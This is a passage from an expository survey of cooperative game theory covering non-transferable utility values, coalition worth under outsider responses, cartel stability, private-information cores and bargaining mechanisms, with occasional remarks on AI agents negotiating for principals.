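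Wayne Shafer found a similar problem in markets. Suppose A owns 100 litres of one ingredient and B owns 100 litres of another. A and B each get one unit of utility from a litre of each ingredient combined, and nothing from either ingredient alone. C owns nothing, but gets half a unit from a litre of either. If everyone's utility is weighted equally, A and B together have a worth of 100. A and C have a worth of 50, because A could give C its whole stock, and so do B and C. The Shapley value is 41.7 for A, 41.7 for B and 16.7 for C, and the three can reach it by sharing out the ingredients. C gets a sixth of the total only because it would benefit if A or B gave it their ingredients, which neither has any reason to do.

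*Non-Symmetric Cardinal Value Allocations* describes another odd result in Shafer's work. If a fourth trader identical to C joins with a weight of zero, C keeps its share and the new trader gets nothing. Aumann's version of the method excludes this case by requiring every weight to be positive, but C still gets a sixth.

Aumann (1985), in *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, replied to both critics. In the earlier paper on the method's requirements, Aumann had described the value as a reasonable compromise given what every coalition could do. On that reading, the value need not be stable as a core division is, so the fact that A and B could do better alone does not refute it. An arbitrator might well give C something in Roth's game, since C can form a productive pair with either of the others.

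A or B might even have a selfish reason to deal with C. If A turns down C's offer of 20 and B then accepts it, A gets nothing. A should take the 20 if it thinks the chance of an agreement with B is below 40 per cent. But A has little reason to fear being left out when A and B can talk freely and sign a binding agreement at once, as cooperative theory normally assumes. Roth's objection seems right as far as predicting what such players will do.

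Harsanyi proposed another solution before Shapley's, and *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets* (Hart, 1985) works it out for both critics' examples. This solution also uses weights, but it requires every smaller coalition to settle on utilities its members can reach, with equal weighted gains from working together. In the round-number version of Roth's game, with equal weights, A and B gain 50 each as a pair. A and C gain only 20 each, because A cannot get more in that pair, and the same is true of B and C. These gains add up to 70 each for A and B and 40 for C, or 180 in total. The three can reach only 100, so each gives up 26.7, leaving A and B with 43.3 each and C with 13.3.

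C's share now depends on what it can offer its partners, and would be zero if it could offer them nothing. In the ingredients example, A gains nothing from any deal with C alone, so the equal gain for that pair is zero, and the final division is 50 for A, 50 for B and nothing for C.

Hart concluded that Harsanyi's solution removes the difficulties, but Roth had said that it also gives counter-intuitive results. C still gets 13.3, which is more than A and B need to concede. Harsanyi's solution is nevertheless a clear improvement in these examples, because it doesn't count transfers that no coalition could make.

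Harsanyi's method has not replaced Shapley's. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, points out that each is the only rule that satisfies formally the same list of requirements. Shapley's method applies them only to what all the players receive together, while Harsanyi's applies them to what every coalition would receive. Hart suggests that Shapley's method may therefore be better suited to games with very many players. Hart (2004), in *A Comparison of Non-Transferable Utility Values*, compares both with a third candidate, due to Michael Maschler and Guillermo Owen, so a theorist who gives up TU also has to choose among several extensions of the Shapley value.

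Harsanyi (1980), in *Comments on Roth's Paper, "Values for Games without Side Payments"*, argued that cooperative solutions in general run into difficulties like those Roth raised, and that the best way to avoid them is to model the bargaining itself as a non-cooperative game.

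## How much is a coalition worth when outsiders can respond?

Both v(S) and V(S) describe what a coalition can get without the other players. A and B can count on getting 60 dollars together only if C cannot affect them, or if they can predict what C will do.

Outsiders sometimes have no influence on what a coalition can get. Traders can exchange goods they already own, and a town can build a park only its residents can use, without taking anything from anyone else. Sometimes outsiders do have influence, but their response is easy to predict. When players compete for a fixed sum, as in the dollar game, outsiders gain exactly what the coalition loses, so they will keep the coalition's share as small as they can. Ray therefore accepts the characteristic function both here and where coalitions have no external effects.

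Von Neumann and Morgenstern devoted more than 400 of their book's 740 pages to games with a fixed total payoff, then applied the same definition of worth to all games. Ray recounts that they knew outsiders would usually rather help themselves than harm the coalition. They argued that a threat of harm can make a coalition pay compensation, but conceded that the real justification was "success in examples". They also argued that players who can pay each other freely will always reach the largest possible total, so every game becomes a contest over a fixed total. Ray objects that a coalition that has broken off talks with outsiders no longer has any agreement with them about such payments.

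### What a coalition can guarantee

Theorists have made the pessimistic assumption precise in two ways. Let s be a joint strategy for the coalition, t a joint strategy for the outsiders, and u(s, t) the coalition's total payoff. Then

- alpha-worth = max over s of [min over t of u(s, t)]
- beta-worth = min over t of [max over s of u(s, t)]

The alpha-worth is the most the coalition can guarantee itself if it moves first and the outsiders, having seen its move, do whatever hurts it most. The beta-worth is the most the outsiders cannot prevent the coalition from getting if they move first and the coalition makes its best reply. The coalition can do at least as well by replying as by going first, so the beta-worth is never below the alpha-worth.

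Suppose a coalition and an outsider each choose heads or tails, and the coalition gets 10 dollars if the choices match and nothing if they differ. The alpha-worth is 0, because an outsider who sees the coalition's choice will pick the opposite. The beta-worth is 10, because a coalition that sees the outsider's choice will copy it. If whoever goes first may toss a coin and hide the result, both worths become 5. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the two worths are always equal when players can randomise in this way, have finitely many strategies and care only about the coalition's total. *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (Aumann, 1961) showed that they can differ when utility is not transferable.

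Both ideas also work without payoffs. An effectivity function, introduced by Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg in 1982, lists the sets of outcomes to which each coalition can confine the final result. If a committee of three chooses among x, y and z by majority, any two members can force x, so {x} is on their list. A single member cannot rule out any outcome, unless the rules let that member veto z, which puts {x, y} on the member's list. In the alpha version, the coalition must be able to confine the result whatever the outsiders do, while in the beta version it may respond to what they do.

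An effectivity function describes what a coalition can force, separately from what its members want. A coalition blocks an outcome if it can restrict the result to outcomes that every member prefers to it. This method doesn't require measuring or transferring utility, so it suits votes and other decisions with no money at stake. But it describes only what a coalition can force, and outsiders may not want to resist the coalition.

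### Three sellers in one market

Suppose three sellers offer the same product and have no costs. The price in dollars is 12 minus the total number of units they sell, and it cannot fall below zero. Each decides how many units to sell.

If two of the sellers sell 3 units each, the third earns q(6 − q) by selling q units, which is greatest when q = 3. Three separate sellers therefore sell 3 units each at a price of 3, and each earns 9. More generally, if the sellers form m groups that compete with each other, each group earns 144 / (m + 1)². If two sellers form a pair, the pair earns 16 in total and the third seller also earns 16. All three together earn 36. Laws against cartels would usually forbid such agreements, but this example assumes the sellers can make them.

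What a seller or a pair could get by leaving the cartel of three depends on how the others would respond. Besides the alpha and beta assumptions, theorists use two in which everyone pursues their own profit. The gamma-worth of a coalition is what it earns if each outsider acts alone, and the delta-worth is what it earns if the outsiders act as one group.

| Assumption | One seller's worth | A pair's worth | Core divisions of the 36 |
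|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha or beta | 0 | 0 | Every division |
| Gamma | 9 | 16 | Those that give each seller at least 9 |
| Delta | 16 | 16 | None |

The first row has zeros because outsiders can always sell 12 units and drive the price to zero. Even the division (36, 0, 0) is then in the core, since a seller who gets nothing in the cartel could also get nothing outside it. Under gamma, each seller must receive at least the 9 dollars it could earn when everybody competes, and the equal division (12, 12, 12) meets this condition. Under delta, each seller must receive at least 16 dollars, so the cartel would need 48 dollars but has only 36.

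Chander (2010), in *Cores of games with positive externalities*, proved that the gamma-core is also non-empty in a broad class of markets where sellers' costs differ. He also showed that the gamma-worth is never below the beta-worth, so any division in the gamma-core is in the alpha- and beta-cores too.

How delta compares with gamma depends on whether outsiders who join forces help or harm everyone else. Here they create a positive externality, because a cartel sells less and raises the price for its rivals. If two firms instead merged to cut their costs and took customers from the third, the externality would be negative and the third firm's delta-worth would be below its gamma-worth. Chander (2015), in *A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games*, notes that the delta-core is smaller than the gamma-core when externalities are positive and larger when they are negative.

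### Would the other two stay together?

A seller who leaves the cartel expecting to earn 16 dollars is assuming that the other two will stay together. They would have 16 dollars to share, so at least one of them would get 8 or less and could earn 9 by leaving. The pair would therefore split, and the seller who left first would also end up with 9. A seller who gets 12 in the cartel has no reason to leave if this would follow.

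*Equilibrium Binding Agreements* (Ray and Vohra, 1997) turned this reasoning into a general method. All the players start in one coalition. A group may leave to form its own coalition, and its members can then make binding agreements with each other but not with anyone outside. Each coalition plays its best reply to the others. Before leaving, a group predicts which further departures would follow, and it leaves only if its members would gain after all of them. The analysis begins with the case where every player is alone, since no group can then split further, and works back towards the case where all the players are together.

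With three sellers, this method gives the same answer as gamma, but not with five. A cartel of all five would still earn 36, or 7.2 each on average.

1. If all five are separate, each earns 4.
2. If there is one pair and three single sellers, the pair earns 5.76, or 2.88 each. The two split up, and everyone gets 4.
3. If there are two pairs and one single seller, each group earns 9, so the paired sellers average 4.5. A seller who left its partner would cause the other pair to split as well, by step 2, and would end up with 4. Both pairs therefore hold together.
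4. If four sellers stay together against one, the four earn 16, or 4 each. Two of them can do better by leaving as a pair, which leads to step 3.

A single seller who leaves the cartel of five therefore ends up with 9. Under the gamma assumption the seller would get 4, and under the delta assumption 16. At least one member of the cartel must get 7.2 or less and would gain by leaving, so the cartel cannot last, even though its breakup reduces the five sellers' total earnings from 36 to 27. Ray and Vohra did the calculation for up to nine sellers. A cartel of everyone can survive with three, four or nine sellers, but not with five to eight.

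These results depend on the model's assumptions. Groups can split but never merge again, so a seller who has left cannot rejoin. Ray and Vohra also assume that a departing group expects the best outcome that meets the model's conditions, but they find that agreements can still be inefficient when the group is very pessimistic.

The method rules out some ways of dividing a coalition's earnings among its members but usually leaves several possible. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (2025) extends Nash's bargaining solution to choose among them. Each coalition maximises the product of its members' gains over what they would get individually if talks failed, subject to the outside options of smaller groups. Those options depend on the bargains that the groups would strike after leaving, so the options and the divisions must be solved for together.

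### One worth for every grouping

In 1963, Robert Thrall and William Lucas proposed recording a coalition's worth under every possible arrangement of the outsiders. Their partition function, v(S; P), gives the worth of coalition S when all the players are divided into the separate groups listed in the partition P. If each coalition's worth is the same in every partition that contains it, the partition function reduces to an ordinary characteristic function.

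In the sellers' market, a group's worth depends only on how many groups there are. A single seller is worth 16 when the other two form a pair and 9 when they don't. The gamma and delta assumptions each give one of these figures. The alpha-worth is 0 because it assumes that outsiders flood the market, which no group maximising its own profit would do.

Finding these figures requires predicting how the groups will compete. If theorists use Nash equilibrium between groups, as Ray does, the partition function is well defined only if every equilibrium gives each group the same total to divide. Otherwise, a coalition's worth is uncertain even when everybody knows which groups have formed. The calculation also assumes that players know one another's costs, and private information would make it harder.

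A partition function grows much faster than a characteristic function as players are added. With three players, it has 10 entries instead of 7. With ten players, it has 562,595 instead of 1,023. Michalak, Dowell and colleagues observe in *Optimal Coalition Structure Generation In Partition Function Games* that computer scientists who study groups of software agents typically use characteristic functions, even though one group's performance may depend on which others form.

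### Maskin's free rider

A partition function does not determine which coalitions will form, a question Eric Maskin took up in his 2003 presidential address to the Econometric Society. In his model, players arrive one at a time and those already present bid for the newcomer's cooperation. In the three-player case, he found that all three join a single coalition if externalities are zero or negative, but may not if externalities are positive. Without externalities, each player's average payoff over all orders of arrival equals their Shapley value.

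*How Can Cooperative Game Theory Be Made More Relevant to Economics?* (Maskin, 2016) illustrates the problem with three players who can produce a public good. Players 1 and 2 can earn 12 together, players 1 and 3 can earn 13, players 2 and 3 can earn 14, and all three can earn 24. A player gets 9 by staying out while the other two cooperate, and everyone gets nothing if nobody cooperates.

Suppose they arrive in the order 1, 2, 3. If player 2 refuses to join player 1, the two compete for player 3:

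- Player 1 would earn 13 with player 3, but could get 9 by letting player 2 win, so it bids at most 13 − 9 = 4.
- Player 2 bids at most 14 − 9 = 5, so it wins at a price of 4 and keeps 10.
- To recruit player 2 at the start, player 1 must therefore offer it 10. It must then pay player 3 another 9, because player 3 could get 9 by staying out.
- That leaves player 1 with 24 − 19 = 5.

Player 1 does better to recruit nobody and collect 9 while the others cooperate. The three then get 9, 10 and 4, one less in total than they could have earned together. The delta assumption describes the outsiders correctly in this case, since players 2 and 3 would get nothing if they split up.

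de Clippel and Serrano (2008), in *Bargaining, Coalitions and Externalities*, showed that Maskin's general results do not extend beyond three players. In one of their examples, four players could earn 120 together and there are no externalities at all. In one order of arrival, they nevertheless form two pairs that earn 100 and 10. The absence of externalities is therefore not enough to guarantee that everyone joins in Maskin's model.

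De Clippel and Serrano still agree with Maskin that positive externalities can keep players from all joining one coalition. They replaced the bidding with a two-stage model, in which players first choose whom to negotiate with and each group then divides its earnings by a rule based on the Shapley value. In the public-good example, player 1 gets 7.5 if all three negotiate together and 9 if it stays out while the other two form a pair.

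Maskin assumes that player 1's refusal is final. Chander objects that players 2 and 3 could dissolve their pair and restart the talks. Suppose everyone expects 8 each from an agreement among all three. Players 2 and 3 have only 14 to share as a pair, or 7 each, so both prefer to restart. Player 1 then gains nothing by staying out. Chander concludes that all the players will cooperate whenever the gamma-core is non-empty and they expect to share their earnings by a division in it.

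Chander's argument makes the gamma assumption a prediction about what outsiders will choose to do, but it requires that the players already agree on the shares and lose nothing by waiting. If players 2 and 3 would each lose more than 1 of the 8 they expect by starting again, they would do better to keep their pair. Whether players can restart talks with little loss also separates Chander's argument from Ray and Vohra's. In the five-seller market, the two pairs stay together because the talks are over. If the sellers could restart them with little loss, each pair might give up its 4.5 per seller for the chance of 7.2.

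### Punishing those who leave

Aumann applied the beta-worth to games that are repeated forever. *Acceptable Points in General Cooperative n-Person Games* (1959) links cooperative outcomes to strong equilibria of the repeated game. A strong equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no coalition can make all its members better off by changing their strategies together. His 1961 paper equated the long-run average payoffs of these equilibria with the beta-core, which is the core under one of the paper's two definitions of what a coalition can achieve.

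The beta-core is connected to repeated games through the outsiders' ability to punish. A payoff list is in the beta-core if, for every coalition, the outsiders have a strategy that leaves at least one member no better off, however the coalition replies. In a repeated game, the outsiders can use that strategy in every round after the coalition deviates. Any profit the coalition makes before the punishment begins does not affect its average over infinitely many rounds.

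In the sellers' market, for instance, one seller could sell 6 units in every round while the other two sell nothing. If one or both of them started selling, the remaining sellers would flood the market from then on. No coalition could therefore raise the average profit of all its members, so even a profit split of (36, 0, 0) can last without a contract.

This punishment is hard to believe because the sellers who carry it out earn nothing while flooding the market. Under grim trigger, by contrast, players punish with a move that is also their best reply. Strong equilibrium doesn't require a threat to be worth carrying out. Sellers could make a shorter period of flooding credible by also punishing anyone who failed to take part, but they would all still gain by agreeing to stop.

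A player that can bind itself in advance doesn't have this problem. Suppose one seller can irrevocably commit to selling 12 units if either of the others rejects its offer. It then offers them 1 dollar each and keeps 34. The others would get nothing by refusing, separately or together, so their alpha-worth of 0 is now an accurate forecast. The first seller loses nothing by making the threat if the others believe it and accept.

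Less extreme threats can have the same effect. Harsanyi, whom Chander quotes, expected each side in a conflict to balance the harm it could do to the other against the cost to itself. Suppose a single seller and a pair of sellers each commit to the amount they will sell if talks fail, choosing it to maximise their own profit minus the other side's. Each side chooses 6 units, and the price falls to zero. Each side's fallback is then its alpha-worth, even though neither was trying to do as much harm as possible.

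What a player can expect to get alone depends on what the others can commit to. If two sellers cannot dissolve their partnership, a third who leaves can count on the delta-worth of 16. In Maskin's example, players 2 and 3 would benefit if they could commit to splitting up whenever player 1 stays out, because player 1 would then get its gamma-worth of 0 and have a reason to join.

The alpha figure may also apply to some sellers but not others. If only one seller can commit to flooding the market, the other two each have a worth of 0, but the committed seller could still expect at least 9 if the talks failed and everyone competed. If two sellers can commit and each threatens to flood the market unless it receives 30 of the 36 dollars, they cannot both get what they demand, and all three may end up with nothing.

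## What happens when agents have private information?

A court can make a buyer pay an agreed price, but it cannot check how much the buyer would have been willing to pay. If the best agreement depends on that amount, the parties have to rely on what the buyer reports, and the buyer will report whatever suits it. An agreement is incentive-compatible if every party does best by reporting its private information truthfully, given that the others do so too. *Incomplete information, incentive compatibility, and the core* (Vohra, 1999) points out that when nobody can verify the facts, incentive compatibility limits which contracts an enforcer can carry out. Making the enforcer stronger does not remove this limit.

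### A buyer and a seller

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) studies the simplest case. A seller owns an object that a buyer may want. Each knows what the object is worth to itself, but thinks the other's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 dollar. They ought to trade whenever the buyer's value is higher. This happens half the time, and the average gain, counting zero when they don't trade, is 1/6 of a dollar.

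Suppose both report their values and trade at the midpoint whenever the buyer's report is higher. If the seller is honest, a buyer with value v who reports r gains vr − 3r²/4 on average, which is greatest when r = 2v/3. A buyer with a value of 0.90 therefore reports 0.60 and gains 0.27 on average, instead of 0.20 from reporting honestly. The seller has the same reason to overstate its value. In an equilibrium that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found, a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12, and a seller with value w asks for 2w/3 + 1/4. If the object is worth 0.40 to the seller and 0.60 to the buyer, the seller asks for 0.52 and the buyer offers 0.48, so they don't trade, even though trading would have gained them 0.20 in total.

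Under these strategies the two trade only if the buyer's value is higher by at least 1/4. The gap d between the values has density 1 − d when the buyer's is higher, so the average gain is

∫ d(1 − d) dd, from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, or about 0.14.

The buyer and seller trade 28 per cent of the time instead of 50. They lose only about 16 per cent of the gains from trade, because the trades they miss are the least valuable ones. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining rules give a higher average gain, as long as either side can walk away once it knows its own value.

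Their reasoning also explains why the two can't get the full 1/6. If they always traded when they should, a buyer with value v would trade with probability v, the chance that the seller's value is lower. A buyer whose value is higher by a tiny amount ε could pretend to have value v and gain about εv more than a buyer whose value really is v. Being honest must therefore give it at least that much more. Adding up these differences from a value of zero, a buyer with value v must gain at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. The same argument gives the seller an average of at least 1/6. Together they must gain at least 1/3 on average, but trade produces only 1/6, so an outsider would have to contribute the rest.

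The argument works only if each side's possible values fill a range and the two ranges overlap. If instead the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's can only be 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 allows every worthwhile trade.

### Signing before anyone knows

The pair's worth rises from 9/64 to 1/6 if the two can sign before either learns its own value. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already found contracts that do this. In the present case, one such contract gives the buyer the object whenever its reported value r is higher than the seller's reported value s. The buyer pays the seller

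1/4 + (r² − s²)/2

whether or not the object changes hands, and a negative figure means that the seller pays the buyer. A buyer with value v who reports r gets the object with probability r. Its average gain is vr − r²/2 plus terms that it cannot affect, so it does best by reporting r = v. The seller also does best by being honest. Each side gains 1/12 on average, and together they gain the full 1/6.

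The contract works only if it is binding. A buyer that has learned its value v expects a gain of v²/2 − 1/12, which is negative if v is below about 0.41. Such a buyer would refuse to sign, or would want to get out if it had already signed. An AI agent whose principal tells it the most it may pay before it starts bargaining already knows its value, so it is too late for this kind of contract unless the principals have signed one themselves.

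Forges, Mertens and Vohra (2002), in *The Ex Ante Incentive Compatible Core in the Absence of Wealth Effects*, define a coalition's worth as the largest expected total payoff its members can reach with an incentive-compatible contract signed before any of them learns its private information. This equals the full-information total if the members can pay each other without limit, each member's preferences depend only on its own information, and one member's information reveals nothing about another's.

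Agents can reduce some uncertainty about worth mainly by learning from experience. The computer scientists Georgios Chalkiadakis and Craig Boutilier model software agents that do not know how capable their possible partners are and revise their beliefs after each job. Suppose a familiar partner brings in 30 dollars a job, and a new one is equally likely to bring in 20 or 36 dollars a job. For a single job, the familiar partner is better on average. With ten jobs ahead, an agent should try the newcomer once. The trial costs 2 dollars on average, but it lets the agent keep the better partner, which raises its average earnings on each of the other nine jobs by 3 dollars.

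### What may a departing group tell its members?

If players already have private information when they consider leaving an agreement, what they can achieve together depends on what they tell each other. In 1978, Robert Wilson defined two versions of the core with opposite assumptions about how much they share. In the coarse core, a coalition may base its objection only on facts that are common knowledge among its members, meaning that every member knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. In the fine core, members may pool all their information. This allows more objections, so the fine core contains fewer agreements.

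Wilson assumed that the enforcer could eventually check the facts. Dutta and Vohra (2003), in *Incomplete Information, Credibility and the Core*, drop that assumption and criticize both versions. In one of their examples, A, B and C each own one unit of a good, and one of three states occurs with equal probability. In each state, one trader knows which state has occurred, and another values every unit at 1.5 instead of 1. The traders have agreed to divide the good as follows.

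| State | Who knows it | Who values a unit at 1.5 | Units for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | 1, 2, 0 |
| 2 | B | C | 0, 1, 2 |
| 3 | C | A | 2, 0, 1 |

In state 1, C knows only that the state isn't 3. Under the agreement, C expects either nothing or two units worth 3 in total, an average of 1.5. Keeping its own unit would be worth 1.25 to it on average, so C is happy with the agreement.

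Now A tells C that the state is 1 and that C is about to lose its unit, and offers to join C in leaving the agreement in return for a tenth of that unit. If A is telling the truth, A ends up with 1.1 units instead of 1, and C with 0.9 instead of none. This is a valid objection under the fine core, and in this example objections of this kind rule out every possible agreement.

But C has no reason to believe A. In state 2, A would lose its own unit under the agreement, so it would want to make the same offer there, and C would be giving up two units worth 3 for nine tenths of a unit worth 1.35. The coarse core excludes the objection because A and C have no common knowledge that narrows down the state. They would therefore have to object in all three states at once, and they cannot both gain by doing that.

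### Offers that prove themselves

The coarse core can be too strict about objections, because some offers credibly reveal private information. In an example from Dutta and Vohra, an object is worth nothing to its seller, 10 or 5 to buyer 1, and 6 or 1 to buyer 2, with each buyer's two values equally likely. Suppose that under the current agreement, buyer 1 always gets the object if it is worth 10 to them, and the seller always receives 5 from the sale. Buyer 1 also pays 1 to buyer 2 whenever buyer 2's value is 6. With a value of 10, buyer 1 therefore gains 4.5 on average.

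If buyer 1 offers the seller 5.10 to deal with it directly, buyer 1 gains 4.90 and the seller gains an extra 10 cents. A buyer with a value of 5 would never offer 5.10, so the seller can infer from the offer alone that buyer 1's value is 10. The agreement is still in the coarse core because that value was not common knowledge before the offer.

Dutta and Vohra call an objection credible if it benefits players whose information is as they claim, and players with different information would not want to make the same claim. The credible core contains the agreements to which no coalition has a credible objection. It lies between the fine and coarse cores once both include incentive constraints. *Information Transmission in Coalitional Voting Games* (Serrano and Vohra, 2005) supports the idea with a model in which a coalition votes on whether to leave, so members can consider what the others'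 votes imply. In *Signaling, Screening, and Core Stability* (Kamishiro, Vohra and Serrano, 2022), players convey information through their bargaining proposals, and the coarse and fine cores both emerge under suitable restrictions on what players infer from unexpected proposals.

### When honesty leaves the core empty

In an incentive-compatible core, both the agreements and the objections to them must make it worthwhile for agents to be honest. Such a core can be empty for reasons unrelated to the outside options considered so far. Any agreement in the incentive-compatible fine core must be efficient whatever the facts turn out to be, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that a buyer and a seller may have no agreement that is both efficient in this sense and incentive-compatible. The incentive-compatible coarse core is never empty for two traders under standard conditions, but Vohra found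 that it can be empty for three.

Money and lotteries often make honesty easier to reward, but Forges and colleagues constructed an example in which the core is empty even with both. Three traders can sign a contract before trader 1, and only trader 1, learns whether the state is s or t. Trader 1 owns a good that it values at 2 in s and 1 in t. Each of the others values the good at 3 in s and 0 in t, so trader 1 should give it up in s and keep it in t.

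Trader 1 needs to receive something worth 2 in state s. If trader 1 is paid in money, it will also report s when the state is t, and collect 2 for a good worth 1. A bonus for reporting t doesn't solve this, because trader 1 would then demand an equal increase for reporting s. Trader 2 alone can solve it by giving trader 1 two units of its own good instead of money. These are worth 2 to trader 1 in s but at most 1 in t, when a second unit adds little.

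When all three cooperate, however, traders 2 and 3 need equal amounts of their two goods in state s, so taking two units from only one of them is wasteful. Taking one unit from each avoids the waste, but those two units together are worth more than 1 to trader 1 in state t, so trader 1 will lie again.

Adding the two states together, each pair can earn 8, and all three could earn 12 if everyone learned the state. By the counting argument from the three-agent example, the core needs a total of at least (8 + 8 + 8)/2 = 12. Keeping trader 1 honest reduces the three traders' total below 12 but doesn't reduce what any pair can earn, so some pair can always do better by leaving. The core remains empty if the numbers change slightly. If the others' preferences had not depended on what trader 1 knows, and payments were unlimited, the core would not have been empty. With a ceiling on payments, it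 may be empty even then.

### Virtual utility

Roger Myerson found a way to treat the cost of keeping players honest as if it were a change in their preferences. In the case of the buyer and seller, the best scheme replaces the buyer's value v with

v − α(1 − v).

If the scheme sells to a buyer with a low value, it has to leave buyers with higher values a larger gain, because they can imitate the low-value buyer. The buyer's value v is therefore adjusted down to v − α(1 − v), where 1 − v is the proportion of possible buyers with a higher value and α measures how much the need for honesty constrains the pair. The seller's value w is adjusted up to w + αw for the same reason. With α = 1/3, the adjusted values are (4v − 1)/3 and 4w/3, and the buyer's exceeds the seller's exactly when v − w is more than 1/4. The two therefore behave like a fully informed pair who have these adjusted values.

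A player's virtual utility generally exaggerates the difference between its real preferences and those of the types that would be tempted to imitate it. In 1984, Myerson used virtual utility to extend both Nash's bargaining solution and Shapley's λ-transfer value to players with private information. Shapley's method treats weighted utility as if players could transfer it, and Myerson's treats virtual utility the same way.

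*Virtual utility and the core for games with incomplete information* (Myerson, 2007) extended the approach to the core. A mediator organises each objection under a plan that gives players a reason to be honest, and may choose the coalition's members at random. Myerson proved that this core is non-empty for a class of games with side payments and independent private information, though the players may have to offer severance payments to discourage a group from leaving.

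### Paying for what the other player knows

For two players who can make side payments, Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai proposed a much simpler solution in 2013, the cooperative-competitive or coco value. It splits a game into a part where the players have the same interests and a part where one gains what the other loses. Let M be half the largest total the two can earn by pooling what they know. Let D be the first player's value in the competitive part, where each player uses only its own information and the first player's payoff is half the amount by which its earnings exceed the second's. The first player gets M + D and the second gets M − D.

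Suppose A and B each choose whether to sell in the north or the south. Only one market has customers today, and A knows which one but B doesn't. A seller alone in the market with customers earns 60, two sellers there earn 40 each, and a seller in the other market earns nothing.

- If they pool their information, both go to the good market and earn 80, so M = 40.
- In the contest, A goes to the good market and B has to guess. Half the time B guesses right and they earn the same. Otherwise A earns 60 more, and half of that is 30. The average is D = 15.

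The coco value is therefore 55 for A and 25 for B. They can reach it if both go to the good market and B pays A 15 for telling it which market that is. Without an agreement, A would earn 50 on average and B 20. If B also knew which market was good, D would be zero and each would get 40, so B gets 15 less because it doesn't know.

The calculation assumes that A will give B a correct tip. If B pays in advance, A can send B to the wrong market and earn 75. Even if B pays only for a correct tip, A earns 60 by misleading B and 55 by being honest. The contract would have to fine A more than 5 for a wrong tip, so the enforcer must be able to find out afterwards which market was good. The coco value is easy to compute, but it includes gains that an incentive-compatible contract may not be able to secure when the enforcer can't check this. It is also hard to extend to three or more players, because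 the requirements that determine it for two become contradictory when combined with a mild condition on players who contribute nothing.

### Disclosure on condition

Players who can prove what they know will often reveal it unprompted. A seller with a good product lets buyers inspect it, so buyers assume the worst about a seller who refuses. But proving one fact may expose another. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries on the verge of war.

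Suppose the disputed territory is worth 1 and each country would lose 0.1 by fighting. Country 2 wins with probability 0.8 if its army is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, so it will accept no less than 0.7 of the territory if strong and 0.3 if weak. If country 1 thinks there is only a one in four chance that the army is strong, it does best to offer 0.3 and risk a war. When the army is strong, both countries would be better off giving country 2 a share of 0.8 than fighting. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that country 1 could then attack. Country 2 will keep them out if it would lose more from that attack than the 0.1 it gains by avoiding war.

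DiGiovanni and Clifton give each player a device that can make both its actions and its disclosures depend on the other players' devices. Country 2's device admits the inspectors only if country 1's device commits country 1 to accept the 0.8 share and leave the weak point alone. Country 1's device makes that commitment only if country 2's device admits the inspectors. A player that submits any other device learns nothing, and the others punish it.

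They proved that the players can then reach any feasible outcome in which each player, given its own information, expects at least the payoff the others could hold it down to. This includes every efficient outcome that meets this condition. Incentive compatibility is no longer necessary, because a player can withhold its information but cannot disclose something false. A buyer and a seller with these devices could trade at the midpoint of their true values whenever the buyer's was higher, and gain the full 1/6 even if both knew their values before they met. The devices do not determine which agreement the players reach, so players who aim for different ones may still fail to cooperate.

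The result depends on agents being able to verify both the private facts and the devices. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents might do this better than people by reading each other's code, but wrote in 2023 that neither AI systems nor human institutions were transparent enough. Showing its code could also reveal information that an agent wanted to disclose only under certain conditions. To prevent this, they propose letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed environment, which deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything that another agent's device refused to disclose. Developers might also have to coordinate, since an agent may not be able to interpret commitments encoded in another company's neural network.

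An agent whose code is fully readable can still prove only what it has been told. A buyer's agent could prove that its principal set a limit of 80 dollars, but not that the principal would have refused to pay 100. Principals who expect their agent to disclose the limit have a reason to set it below what they would really pay, so the agents may miss a worthwhile trade even if neither agent lies.

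## Can self-interested bargaining produce the cooperative solutions?

Harsanyi's advice to model the bargaining itself follows a suggestion of Nash's. In his 1953 paper on two-person games, Nash derived the same solution in two ways. He modeled the steps of a negotiation as moves in a non-cooperative game and looked for its equilibrium, and he showed that only one division satisfies a few general requirements. He thought each derivation helped to justify the other. Game theorists now use "Nash program" to mean the search for bargaining games whose equilibria are cooperative solutions, such as the core or the Shapley value.

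Serrano (2020), in *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program*, describes two ways to read such results. They can explain a solution. If one style of bargaining leads to the Shapley value, theorists know more about when to expect it, though the explanation is convincing only if the model resembles real bargaining. The results can also help someone design a procedure that leads self-interested players to a chosen division. Such a procedure has to work even if the organiser knows less than the players do. Serrano suggests, for instance, asking every European Union country to prepare a plan for sharing a common budget, and then drawing one country at random to propose its plan. Each country would have to work out beforehand what the others would accept.

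### Two players

Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains, is the only rule that meets four requirements:

- The players leave no gains unused.
- Players in identical positions get the same.
- Changing the scale on which a player's utility is measured does not change the outcome.
- Removing an option they would not have chosen does not change it either.

In the earlier example, A's utility was its money and B's was the square root of its money. The solution gave A 66.7 of the 100 dollars and B 33.3. Nash also assumed in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) that the two bargainers have equal bargaining skill and fully know each other's preferences.

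In Nash's bargaining game, two players each demand a share of 100 dollars. Both get what they asked for if the demands total 100 dollars or less, and otherwise both get nothing. Any two demands that add up to exactly 100 form a Nash equilibrium, so equilibrium alone doesn't predict how the players will split the money. To narrow the prediction, Nash made the players slightly unsure how much money there is. Demanding another dollar then raises the risk of exceeding the total by the same amount for either player. Each player raises its demand until the added risk from another dollar offsets the percentage gain in its utility.

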